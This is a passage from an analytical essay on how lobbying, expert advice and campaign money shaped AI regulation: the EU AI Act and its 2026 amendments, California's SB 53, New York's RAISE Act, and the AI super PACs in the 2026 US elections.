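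The start-ups also look less successful when their demands are compared with the outcomes. Aleph Alpha wanted no rules on models, but the Act includes them. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, unsuccessfully opposed disclosing training data, but he largely got the focus he wanted on the most powerful models. In its October paper, Microsoft had asked lawmakers to separate ordinary foundation models from advanced ones by computing power and to put stricter duties only on the advanced ones, which is close to what the Act does. Google opposed dividing models into tiers at all, but the Act does so.

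The industry also didn't get everything it wanted after November. Wang describes the December deal as a further retreat, but lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 brought more models under the strict rules. If the Parliament was the one that insisted on the lower figure, it got something in return for giving up its broader duties.

The three governments may have needed little persuading. France and Germany wanted AI companies of their own, and ministers worried about depending on American and Chinese technology. Mistral gave them a specific company to defend and a spokesman for this concern. Without Mistral, France would probably still have complained about the Parliament's text, but it would have been less likely to risk the whole law over it.

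In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied for softer rules. According to the journalist Luca Bertuzzi, people involved in the Act noticed that the US tech giants had lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The talks gave the two companies a shared interest, but they don't show that Microsoft directed the campaign. Mistral also had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Its CEO, Arthur Mensch, later called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us".

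### What civil society won and lost

The Parliament approved the Act on March 13, 2024, and the Council on May 21. Three weeks after the Parliament's vote, the coalition of rights groups that had campaigned on the bill for three years, with European Digital Rights (EDRi) among its leading members, compared the text with its demands. The results appear in Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

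| Demand | Final Act |
|---|---|
| Full ban on facial recognition in public places | Partial ban on live use, with exceptions for police; searches of recorded footage stay legal |
| Full ban on emotion recognition | Illegal at work and in education; legal for police and migration authorities |
| Assessments of the effect on fundamental rights | Included, but with no duty to consult the people affected |
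| Complaints and redress | People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation; public interest groups cannot complain for them |
| Public register of high-risk systems | Developers and public bodies must register; private users need not, and police and migration entries are secret |
| Access for people with disabilities | Required for high-risk systems |
| Same rules for exported systems | Rejected |
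| National security exceptions only case by case | Blanket exemption |

The coalition says it "successfully convinced" the EU institutions to require impact assessments. The order of events supports this claim, since the Commission's proposal did not include the requirement, the Parliament added it, and the final text kept it for many users of high-risk systems. Some officials in Padeiro's study also said civil society had shaped parts of the Act on privacy and ethics, and two preferred dealing with these groups over the companies.

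The assessments are weaker than the coalition wanted. An organization must list the risks to people and say what it will do if they materialize, but it has no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. Negotiators removed the requirement to involve outside groups in the last stages of the talks. (The "fundamental rights checks" that Corporate Europe Observatory describes as deleted were a separate duty on developers of general-purpose models.)

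Governments' own demands explain the coalition's losses on biometric surveillance better than company lobbying does. The member states, which had a vote on the text, asked for broad exceptions for policing and national security, and European interior ministries wanted to use facial recognition. The coalition still won a partial ban, but it has mixed feelings about it because the exceptions give some live uses an explicit legal basis in the EU for the first time.

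### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose developers only briefly. A Code of Practice supplies the details, and a developer can follow the Code to show that it complies with the law. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft it from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants commented in plenary sessions and workshops. Formally, this was expert advice with wide public participation.

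Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies attended, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, according to a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. Charities, publishers and small businesses mostly took part by voting with emojis on other people's questions in an online tool. The investigators concluded that the companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. A Commission spokesman denied this and said that all participants could contribute equally and by the same routes.

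The spokesman's claim is hard to reconcile with workshops that only developers could attend. There was a defensible reason to hold them, however, because developers must carry out the tests that the Code describes and the experts needed to know what was feasible. The investigators' evidence on access is stronger than their evidence on the Code's content. To show that the workshops weakened the Code, they would need to link particular deletions to particular requests. The US government had also written to the Commission to object to the Code, so companies weren't the only source of pressure.

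The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, about two months late. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral agreed to sign it. Meta refused, which suggests that at least one large company still considered it too demanding.

Companies can also influence the technical standards that spell out the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. An anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that a company might have one employee and six or seven consultants in a standards group, and that the consultants don't have to name their clients. The participant expected the standards to fall far short of the spirit of the Act. One person's account isn't enough to show how common this is, but standards work takes hours every week that most charities can't spare.

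Digital companies' spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). The number of full-time technology lobbyists in Brussels rose from 699 in 2023 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. These totals cover all digital laws, so they don't show how much went into the AI Act.

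### The 2026 amendments

In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed to delay and simplify them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Parliament approved an amended version on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026), by the Irish law firm Matheson, describes the changes.

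| Provision | Act of 2024 | Text the Parliament approved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for AI in products with their own safety laws | From August 2, 2027 | From August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | From August 2, 2026 | From December 2, 2026 |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development |
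| Industrial machinery | Act applies directly | Mostly under machinery law |
| Systems a company judges not to be high-risk | Company must register them | Company must still register them, with fewer details |
| AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images without consent | No specific ban | Ban, with compliance due by December 2, 2026 |

In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip equipment maker ASML, had publicly called for a two-year pause. The US tech giants also wanted lighter rules. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that found the Commission's proposal closely aligned with these companies' demands. The Commission also had a practical reason for a delay, since the technical standards companies were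 supposed to follow were not ready.

The Social Democrats in the Parliament called the Commission's package unacceptable deregulation, while far-right parties quickly supported it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU digital omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*. Meta had met a far-right MEP once in the previous parliamentary term, but in the current term it had already held 38 meetings with members of the three groups furthest to the right. The researcher Bram Vranken, whose organization published the figures, attributes the increase largely to the far right's existing support for deregulation, so Meta was mostly meeting people who already agreed with it. These groups hold well under half the seats, so the 423 votes must have included many MEPs from the center.

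Opponents of the package got some of it changed. The Commission had wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that they exempt from the high-risk rules, a requirement Microsoft had disliked in 2023. The Parliament and the Council restored it, along with a strict test of necessity for using sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to detect bias. The ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent tightened the Act. Another change makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising many systems that run on their developer's own general-purpose model. This strengthens central enforcement, though a large company may also prefer one regulator to 27.

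The delays stayed in the text and may be its most valuable part for companies. A hiring system that would have come under the rules in August 2026 gets another 16 months, and opponents of the rules get the same time to seek further changes. After the June vote, the Council still had to adopt the text formally, and Matheson expected it to do so before August 2.

Companies are also lobbying over how each member state applies the Act. In August 2026 Mistral registered with the German parliament to lobby on the country's implementing bill. In its entry in the Bundestag Lobbyregister, *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act* (2026), the company asks for an implementation that favors innovation and involves little bureaucracy. The responsible German ministry had promised much the same in 2024.

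## Expert advice: experiments on legislators and the frontier AI laws of 2025

The European Commission had independent experts write its Code of Practice. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state on frontier models when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Exactly one year later he signed a safety law that, according to his office, builds on their report. People who think expertise moves policy can cite this sequence because the governor, the bill's author and the main companies were the same both times.

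Their argument starts from how little legislators can know about most of what they vote on. In an interview for Grossmann's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), the political scientist Christian Fong recalled reading bills that were before Congress to decide how he would vote. He couldn't make sense of about three-quarters of them, even though he knew his own opinions and didn't have to win an election. Party loyalty doesn't help a legislator much with a technical bill, whether on fishing nets or on testing AI models. Someone who can explain what the bill would do may therefore have a lot of influence, at least until voters and interest groups take sides.

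Researchers can test the effect of expert advice better than most claims about influence, because they can choose at random which legislators receive it. The legislators who don't receive it show what would have happened without it.

### Stories and facts about AI

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran such an experiment on AI policy. In late 2021, working with a non-partisan AI think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US to invite them to a webinar. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six emails (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Two told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after an error by facial recognition software. Two gave expert information, with fact sheets. The other two, for the control group, only described the think tank and linked to its website.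 Within each pair, one email stressed economic and technological competition and the other stressed ethics.

The researchers then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for the webinar or attended it. According to *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, their journal article on the experiment, expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email (an invented figure), about 128 would have responded to the expert information and 134 to the story.

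Legislators of both parties engaged as much with the ethical emails as with the economic ones. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that legislators with the fewest sources of information were harder to reach, which is awkward for anyone who wants to inform legislators cheaply.

The experiment partly supports the expert view, since facts about a technical subject got legislators' attention. But the facts got no more attention than a story did, and people don't need to be experts to tell a story. Residents who have lived near a data center, or parents who have lost a child, often have better stories than a professor. The same think tank sent every email, so the experiment doesn't show how well either approach would work for a sender with less standing.

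Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators will vote. A click takes little effort and doesn't commit the legislator to anything. It may come from an assistant, or from someone looking for arguments against regulation. The researchers didn't measure what legislators later sponsored or voted for, so the 28% rise in engagement may not have changed any law.

### Briefings on real bills

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, ran an experiment closer to actual decisions. In 2015 he worked as an unpaid intern for the veterans' caucus in a Southern state legislature, which he doesn't name. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) describes how he prepared research on 16 bills about veterans and met 76 of the 99 members of the lower house, nearly all in person. He drew four of the bills at random for each legislator, handed over a one-page report on each bill, and discussed them, usually for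 about 15 minutes in all.

Zelizer's experiment covered 1,216 pairs of a legislator and a bill, 304 with a briefing and 912 without. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. The first rate is about two-thirds higher, but the difference comes to only about 16 extra signatures. The bills were popular and mostly non-partisan, and Zelizer warns that the effects might be smaller on contested issues.

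One bill had a drafting error that alarmed powerful interest groups, and his briefings on it were critical. Legislators who had heard the criticism were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it, although its sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that information can change votes, but it comes from one bill and roughly 19 briefed legislators.

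The briefings could do little about a bill's cost. Only six of the 16 bills reached the floor. One bill that failed would have helped students training as military officers keep their state scholarships, a cause few politicians would oppose. Zelizer thinks it failed because it would have cost at least $200,000 a year.

Information also spreads between legislators. Many members of this legislature shared offices, and the office-mates of briefed legislators became more likely to cosponsor the same bills. Zelizer told Grossmann that this indirect effect was about 60% as large as the direct one. Fong found a similar effect in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session. They already agreed 73% of the time, so there wasn't much room for an increase.

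The effect of a briefing can depend on who delivers it. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a follow-up in the same legislature. A legislative staffer briefed some members, and a disabled veteran who was well known there as a citizen advocate gave others the same information. The staffer's briefings raised support by about four points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. The advocate's briefings had no detectable effect, though he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

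In three further experiments in a Northern state, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association for colleges emailed research to legislators and asked them to tweet support for education programs. None had a detectable effect either, and in the last one no legislator tweeted. The advocate's group had few legislators and the other experiments measured tweets, so small effects could have gone unnoticed, but the results suggest that legislators discount information from people who represent a cause or a client. If so, experts whom officials have invited start with an advantage over those who represent a campaign or a company.

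### Do officials accept evidence they dislike?

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, found that local and state policymakers moved their beliefs and policy preferences toward expert evidence, whichever party it favored. In a national survey, he showed them established expert findings on three policy debates, chosen so that some suited Republicans and others suited Democrats. The result held both when he compared officials who had read different material and when he looked for changes in the same official's answers. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran his code and found the results almost perfectly reproducible, with a few minor inconsistencies.

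A newer experiment suggests that the quality of the evidence matters too. *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, written by the researchers for Good Authority, describes how 232 elected local officials each read strong or weak evidence on two of four policies (cash assistance, rent control, stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence, a crime prevention method). Strong evidence, drawn from multiple studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as one small study or a news report, barely changed opinions. Conservatives found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing.

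Both studies measured survey answers from officials who were not being lobbied at the time and who knew that no law depended on their answers. Much of the evidence on catastrophic AI risk consists of laboratory tests, forecasts and analogies, because no such catastrophe has happened. A lot of that evidence might also count as weak by the standard of this experiment.

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy*, by Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, reports an experiment in which randomly chosen mayors were told about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. But Brazilian mayors have considerable power to choose policies themselves, and reminder letters are cheap and have no industry campaigning against them. A frontier AI law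 has to get through a legislature and a governor while companies fight it.

None of these experiments presented officials with eminent experts who disagreed, as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did with Fei-Fei Li over SB 1047.

### The governor's working group

Newsom chose Li to lead his study with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former state supreme court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025, invited public comments and released the final version on June 17. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 24 outside reviewers of the draft. They included Bengio, who had urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known skeptic of predictions of AI catastrophe.

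The report takes no position on any bill. Its main idea is "trust but verify", which means that the law should draw on what companies know about their own systems but give outsiders ways to check it. The report supports this with two historical cases in which the public lacked information that companies had. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and the energy industry had its own internal evidence on climate change. The report does not assume that AI companies have the same motives.

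They also argue against waiting for harm before acting. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. They accept evidence from modeling, adversarial testing and comparisons with other industries, which is a broader standard of evidence than the one in the experiment on local officials.

Part of the report describes what had changed since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Most of this information came from the companies' own documents. These developments gave Newsom a new reason to sign a bill in 2025, or at least one he could present as new.

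### From the report to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a much smaller bill, covering whistleblower protection and CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. The Senate passed that version 37 to 0. In July, after the working group's final report, Wiener added a requirement that developers publish their safety practices. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes the bill as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations.

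The strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

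| What the report recommended | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| More public information about safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and review it every year; all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protection for employees who work on safety risks |
| A system for reporting harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
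| Evaluation by outsiders, with legal protection for them | Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any; no protection for evaluators |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | A state department recommends changes to the legislature every year |

The law leaves the content of a safety framework to the company. A developer must explain whether and how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and it can't make materially false or misleading statements about them. The law lets the public see a weak framework but doesn't require a better one.

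Several of the strongest parts of SB 1047 did not return.

| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Developers must be able to shut down every copy they control | No such duty |
| Annual outside audit from 2026 | No audit |
| Safety incidents reported within 72 hours | Usually 15 days |
| Whistleblower rules cover contractors | Contractors excluded |
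| Identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power | No checks |
| A board to oversee the rules | No board |
| Penalties of up to 10% of a model's training compute cost, and 30% for later violations | Penalties of up to $1 million |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have been ten times SB 53's maximum. SB 53's penalty is easier to trigger, however, because a company breaks the law by failing to publish its framework, and the state doesn't have to show any harm or imminent threat.

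The committee's analysis lists the changes that legislators made to meet objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower rules. They also let companies keep their risk assessments of models in internal use private, giving the state only confidential summaries. Another change overrode local rules on frontier models, although California opposed a similar override of state rules by Congress.

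The audit requirement is a good test of whether the experts or the companies had more influence, because they wanted different things. The report had called third-party evaluation a key way to make AI development more transparent. Opponents wanted the requirement removed, and the final law has none. The law doesn't contradict the report, which didn't specifically call for mandatory audits, but the experts had the least success where the industry resisted.

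SB 53 also met the four Anthropic requests that SB 1047's final text had not met or had met only in part. They concerned reporting deadlines, contractors, identity checks and the catch-all category of harm. Anthropic supported SB 53, and these terms may have helped win its support, though other companies had objected to some of the same SB 1047 provisions.

Two of SB 53's three sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. On September 13 the Senate accepted the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). As with SB 1047, Senate support fell between the first vote and the last, but this time the governor signed the bill.

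### New York's RAISE Act

New York enacted a similar law without a governor's expert panel. Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Democrat and former software engineer, wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. According to the California report, the bill at first included annual third-party audits. These had been removed by June 2025, when both houses passed the bill by large majorities.

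The version they passed was still stricter than SB 53. It required developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models to write and publish safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Most importantly, they could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

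Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as they had SB 1047. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it for the next six months. By December she was reportedly proposing to replace most of its text with language from SB 53. She signed the bill that month after legislative leaders agreed to amend it in the next session, a common way for New York governors to change a bill without vetoing it.

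| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Safety incidents | Reported within 72 hours | Reported within 72 hours |
| Highest penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
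| Oversight | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |

The industry got the release ban removed and the maximum penalties cut by 90%. Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much shorter than California's, and gained a dedicated office. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result, which suggests large developers could accept it. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, since matching rules in two big states would make it harder to complain about a patchwork of state laws. That argument mattered in December 2025, when President Trump had just ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws.

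### Where the laws stand in 2026

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The public still has little information about how well it works. The state's emergency office and the attorney general don't have to publish their first summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports until January 1, 2027. The plan for the CalCompute cluster is due by the same date, and the cluster depends on legislative funding. New York's amended law also takes effect on January 1, 2027.

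Congress could still override much of both laws. Lima-Strong (2025) noted this risk in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*, the day after Newsom signed SB 53. The FRONTIER Act covers nearly the same subjects, though its sponsors now promise to leave stricter state rules in place.

### Content, cover or selection

The simplest reading of the California case is that the experts supplied the content. The timing supports this, since Wiener added the transparency duties after the report came out. Newsom's office also knew the text well. The report expressed hope that California would offer a "blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". When Newsom signed SB 53, he called the law a blueprint and wrote of "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

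But Wiener didn't need the working group to think of these provisions, because SB 1047 already included published safety protocols, incident reports, whistleblower protections and CalCompute. Advocacy groups and Wiener's staff had worked on them for more than a year before the final report. The experts may have influenced which parts of the old bill returned. They made detailed recommendations on transparency and didn't ask for a ban on dangerous releases, and the new bill took roughly the same approach.

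It is also possible that the panel mainly gave Newsom political cover. He had vetoed a popular bill and said he wanted a better one, so he needed a way to sign something similar without admitting a mistake. In 2024 he had complained that SB 1047 picked out models by their size and cost, but SB 53 also uses a computing threshold. The working group called such thresholds imperfect but often necessary in its report, so Newsom could cite experts when he accepted a test he had criticized a year earlier.

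The California Governor's Office also used the report against Trump. Its release on the day of publication, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), contrasted the experts' work with the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Still, providing political cover can be a real form of influence. If Newsom would not have signed any frontier law without an expert panel's backing, the panel was decisive, even if it supplied little of the text.

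Wiener, who said the governor's office had never engaged with his own office over SB 1047, thanked Newsom in 2025 for "working with us to refine the legislation", according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The governor's staff had helped to adjust SB 53, Anthropic supported it, and it cost companies far less than SB 1047, so Newsom might have changed his mind and signed it even without the report.

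Critics can also say that Newsom chose experts who would agree with him. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 before he appointed her, and none of the three leaders had campaigned for the bill. This probably affected the result, since a panel led by Hinton or Bengio would have been more likely to recommend limits on releasing dangerous models. But the report didn't simply repeat the industry's position. It endorsed outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, and it described growing evidence of the dangers that SB 1047's supporters had warned about. All three leaders later praised SB 53 as a step toward their principles.

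New York is an imperfect comparison. Hochul had no such panel, yet she cut a stricter bill back to something close to SB 53. This suggests that a Democratic governor under pressure from the technology industry would end up with a disclosure law with or without an expert report. But Hochul had California's text to copy. Without SB 53, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act or signed a stronger version, so the working group may have influenced New York's law indirectly.

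Zelizer's results suggest a more modest role for expertise, because his briefings mostly persuaded legislators who were already inclined to support a bill. When eminent scientists disagree, an official who appoints a panel can partly control which of them the public sees as the state's experts.

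## Does campaign money decide? The AI super PACs of 2026

Supporters and opponents of AI regulation spent about $27 million on the 2026 congressional primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Most of it went through super PACs, US political committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Such spending is one obvious way industry could decide AI policy, but political scientists who have studied political money have mostly found little effect.

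### What money buys in Washington

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), is the broadest test. Studies of lobbying often start from dramatic cases, so the researchers built a random sample of the issues lobbyists work on. They drew organizations from federal lobbying reports, giving the most active ones a better chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicare payments for social workers. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

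They treated everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue as one side, added up each side's resources (campaign contributions, lobbying budgets, former officials on the payroll and so on) and recorded which side got its way. The side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47% of the 64 issues where they could make the comparison. The side with the bigger lobbying budget won on 52%. Both figures are close to chance.

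One reason is that wealthy groups provoke wealthy opponents and often work with poorer allies, so the two sides tend to have similar resources. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. In seven of those, the richer side was defending existing policy, and it won six. In the other twelve, the richer side wanted a change, and policy changed in five.

The researchers also estimated how much a resource advantage helped, holding other factors constant, by comparing sides at the 20th and 80th percentiles for resources relative to their opponents. For sides defending existing policy, the chance of keeping it for two years rose from 76% to 94%. For sides seeking a change, the chance of getting one rose from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer detectable for sides seeking change. The president mattered more than money, since the chance that defenders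 kept the existing policy fell from 88% to 29% when the administration wanted a change.

People who think money decides policy can accept all of these figures, because existing policy already reflects earlier fights, which the wealthy may have won, and a study of policy changes doesn't measure that advantage. Baumgartner and colleagues make this point themselves, using the example of banks that profited for years from federal student loans. Baumgartner told UNC Endeavors, "It's not that money doesn't matter." A Cato Institute review adds that money guarantees a role in policy fights, while the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda.

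### The two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. According to Stan, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists the AI company Perplexity and Ron Conway, the investor who opposed SB 1047, as donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

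Public First started a few months later to counter it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and the president of ARI, helps lead the group. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has fought attempts to override state laws, though Carson told CNBC that he could accept pre-emption as part of a comprehensive federal law. The two networks therefore disagree more about how strictly to regulate AI, and who should do it, than about whether to regulate it. Each network has a Democratic arm and a Republican arm.

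In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the company did so partly because "vast resources" were flowing to opposing groups. Anthropic barred the network from spending this money on elections, but the condition may not matter much, because using the money for public education leaves more of the network's other donations for campaigns. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million himself. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but Carson says they include employees of OpenAI and Google.

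The networks' own fundraising totals are higher than those in official records. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In June, federal filings showed a little over $75 million. The larger figure probably includes pledges, or money held by affiliates that don't file as super PACs.

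Their spending was closer. By the end of June, Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries and Public First $20 million, so spending by each side had prompted spending by the other, much as in the 98 lobbying fights.

cainhillier, in *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, applies the research on lobbying to these networks and expects the industry side to have an edge, because it is defending the current light-touch rules. In one set of US cases, 81% of lobbyists defending existing policy reported at least some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change. But Leading the Future's main federal goal, overriding state AI laws, would itself be a change. On that question Public First is the one defending existing policy.

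### New York's 12th District

In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to keep Bores out of Congress because of his work on the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. On June 23, 2026, Micah Lasher, another member of the state Assembly, beat him 39% to 35%, a margin of a few thousand votes.

The industry did not get a friendlier candidate. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and unlike Bores he supports a moratorium on data centers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wasn't crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

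Published spending totals for the race differ mostly because they count different groups. The sources that give a figure for Leading the Future's campaign against Bores all put it at about $8 million. Rogelberg adds $19 million spent for Bores by all the super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules, for a total of $27 million. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports more than $18 million spent for him, about $12 million of it by Public First. Sledge gives $21.3 million for Leading the Future and Public First alone, which implies about $13 million from Public First. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Public First therefore probably spent between $12 million and $15 million, and other groups that wanted stricter rules spent the remaining $4 million to $7 million.

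None of these totals includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave in support of Lasher. Bores's side spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, but with Bloomberg's money included, about $18 million was spent against Bores and $19 million for him. Outside spending was therefore nearly even, although the race is often described as one in which the side with more money lost. The result tells us little about what would happen if one side spent far more than the other.

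The result also doesn't show what $8 million of attacks achieved. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, Nathan Calvin of Encode said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. That may be partly true, but Bores also had $19 million spent on his behalf, and little-known candidates often rise as a primary approaches. Rogelberg reports that Lasher was the favorite. The margin was so small that the attacks could also have made Bores lose. Separating these effects would require polls taken before and after the advertisements in areas that did and didn't see them.

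### The November results

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, according to Stan, who cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White. About a third of that went to Bores's primary.

Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost.

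*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress on election night. Republicans in close races lost whichever of the two AI networks funded them. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but the swing to Democrats is a simpler explanation for much of what happened. Anger about data centers may have contributed to that swing, and it decided dozens of local ballot measures the same day. But the losses mainly show that a few million dollars couldn't protect a candidate in a bad year for the party.

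The networks had already avoided most close general election races. By late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested ones, according to Sledge. People Sledge interviewed think the companies held back because they had realized how unpopular AI had become. Another reason is that the primary effectively picks the member of Congress in a safe district, so money has more influence in the primary. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, most of it on races whose outcome was in doubt.

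### Why a high win rate proves little

Super PACs advertise how often their candidates win. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost and two had primaries still to come. Public First had lost one of its 11 races, Bores's. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who nearly always win.

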